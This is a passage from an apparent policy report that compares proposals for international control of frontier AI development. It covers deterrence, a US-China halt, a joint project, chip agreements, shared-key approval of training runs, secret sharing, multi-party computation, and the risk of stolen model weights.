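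*Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that mutual deterrence would slow both sides of the race, but warns that AI could make monitoring so good that covert sabotage became infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state that expected to secure its data centres next year would give its rival a reason to attack this year, as in Powell's model of shifting power. Restraint based on deterrence could also end without notice, as soon as one government decided that nobody could stop it.

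The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes much the same threat but sets rules for carrying it out. A member that attacked would need credible evidence, should normally have tried sanctions first, and would have to state publicly what would end the attack. Governments may not follow these rules in an emergency.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who gains most | Who decides | Who has little or no say | What could undermine it |
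|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' halt | States that fear superintelligence, and China, which is behind | The United States and China, each with a veto | All other countries | Hidden chips, better methods, or one government losing its fear |
| Forethought's joint project | The United States, then the other founders | The United States, with checks by the founders | China and most of the world | AGI that makes the allies unnecessary, or a Chinese attempt to race or attack |
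| Belfield's chip agreement | The United States and its chip-making allies | The countries that supply the chips | China, and countries that import chips | Chinese chips and smuggling |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*'s deterrence | The state that is behind | Each state able to attack | States unable to attack | Data centres that rivals cannot sabotage |

Only the halt gives China a meaningful vote. China is the country best able to wreck any of these arrangements, so the joint project and the chip agreement start with a serious weakness, according to the revised claim about balance. They may still be easier to set up, because allies trust one another more and the United States would give up less.

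### Shared keys to a data centre

Several proposals would build joint control into the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a shared "start switch" for large training runs. The chips would begin a run only after every party had signed the job with a secret digital key. The paper calls the idea speculative and says only extreme circumstances might justify it. Belfield compares the switch to giving each party a veto.

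Several parties can share one key using simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. Its designer picks a random line that starts at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three parties one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two parties can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One party alone learns nothing, because a line from any starting number could pass through its point. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic. To require six parties out of nine, as Forethought does for its weights, the designer would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

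Companies already use this kind of sharing to protect digital currencies. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the parties can sign a transaction together without putting the full key in one place.

The number of parties strongly affects how reliably a joint licensing system would run. Suppose data centres need a new licence every month, and each government independently approves it 98% of the time. If there are two governments and both must approve, the chance of a full year without interruption is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. If there are nine and any six are enough, it is more than 99.9%. But the United States and China could not use majority voting on their own, because a majority of two is both, so each would have a veto. Adding neutral countries would make majority voting possible, but the others could then outvote one of the superpowers, which neither would readily accept.

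*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three proposals for shared approval and finds no prototype of any of them. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to manage them or what should happen if a government does not answer a request for approval. If the chips stopped when a government did not answer, it could shut down its partners' data centres by doing nothing, but if they kept running, a state could start a forbidden run while communications were down.

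A key is also of little use if the building's owner can alter the chips. One design adds a second processor that erases its secrets if anyone breaks into it, but making it highly secure against physical attack could take several years. Scher and colleagues expect that chip controls able to resist secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites.

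### Who may run the finished model

Countries that jointly control training must still decide who may use the model afterwards. In Belfield's account, the project could either keep the weights and answer requests over the internet or send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. Keeping the weights is more secure and lets the operator cut off a customer who misuses the model. Members might still want their own copies, which could answer faster and would not depend on a foreign operator.

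Belfield compares the licensed copies to fuel that a central enrichment plant sends to nuclear power stations. But unlike a power station, which uses up its fuel and needs more, a licensee needs to receive the weights only once. To keep its hold over licensees, the project would have to offer them better models later or retain control of the chips that run the weights.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses ways to make a model run only with every party's agreement. One is secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on a problem together without any of them seeing all the data. This is still far too slow, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that speed, an answer of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, would take about 33 hours. Running the model in sealed areas inside ordinary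 chips adds less than 7% to the running time, but everyone has to trust the company that made the chip, and China would have little reason to trust an American manufacturer.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler way to split a model. One essential part would stay in a central data centre, and computers elsewhere would have to contact it for every answer. The centre's operators would know that someone was using the model and could refuse to run their part. A determined user might train a replacement for the missing part, so this works only if that part is hard to imitate.

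The designs also differ in how they share access and income. The halt creates no shared profits, and owners could keep selling access to existing models. In Forethought's project, a yearly profit of $100 billion would bring the United States $52 billion, or about $150 per American. China, if it stayed out but in good standing, would get about $1 billion, or less than a dollar per person. Part of this difference is fair, because members would have paid for their shares and China would not. Still, a share of the profits alone would give China little reason to stop its own frontier training. Access might matter more, since a country could gain more from using the model in its factories and hospitals than from the project's profits. But the project could withdraw access, and under Forethought's proposal the project's members would decide whether a country was still in good standing.

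All these rules depend on keeping the weights secure. A country that left Intelsat could not take a satellite network with it, and the other members could stop serving it. But a country that leaves an AI project with a copy of the weights can run the model for as long as it has a small number of suitable chips. It can also train the copy further, remove its safeguards or pass it on, and the other members cannot get the copy back by expelling the country.

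A stolen copy would therefore weaken a member's reason to stay, as the new cable did in the earlier satellite example. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders protects them in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. If the chips do this outside a sealed area, a host government that controls the building may be able to copy the weights.

A copy of a model's weights loses value if the remaining members keep building better models, so a joint project gives its members some reason to stay even after a leak. Under a halt, by contrast, a stolen copy of the best existing model would not become outdated.
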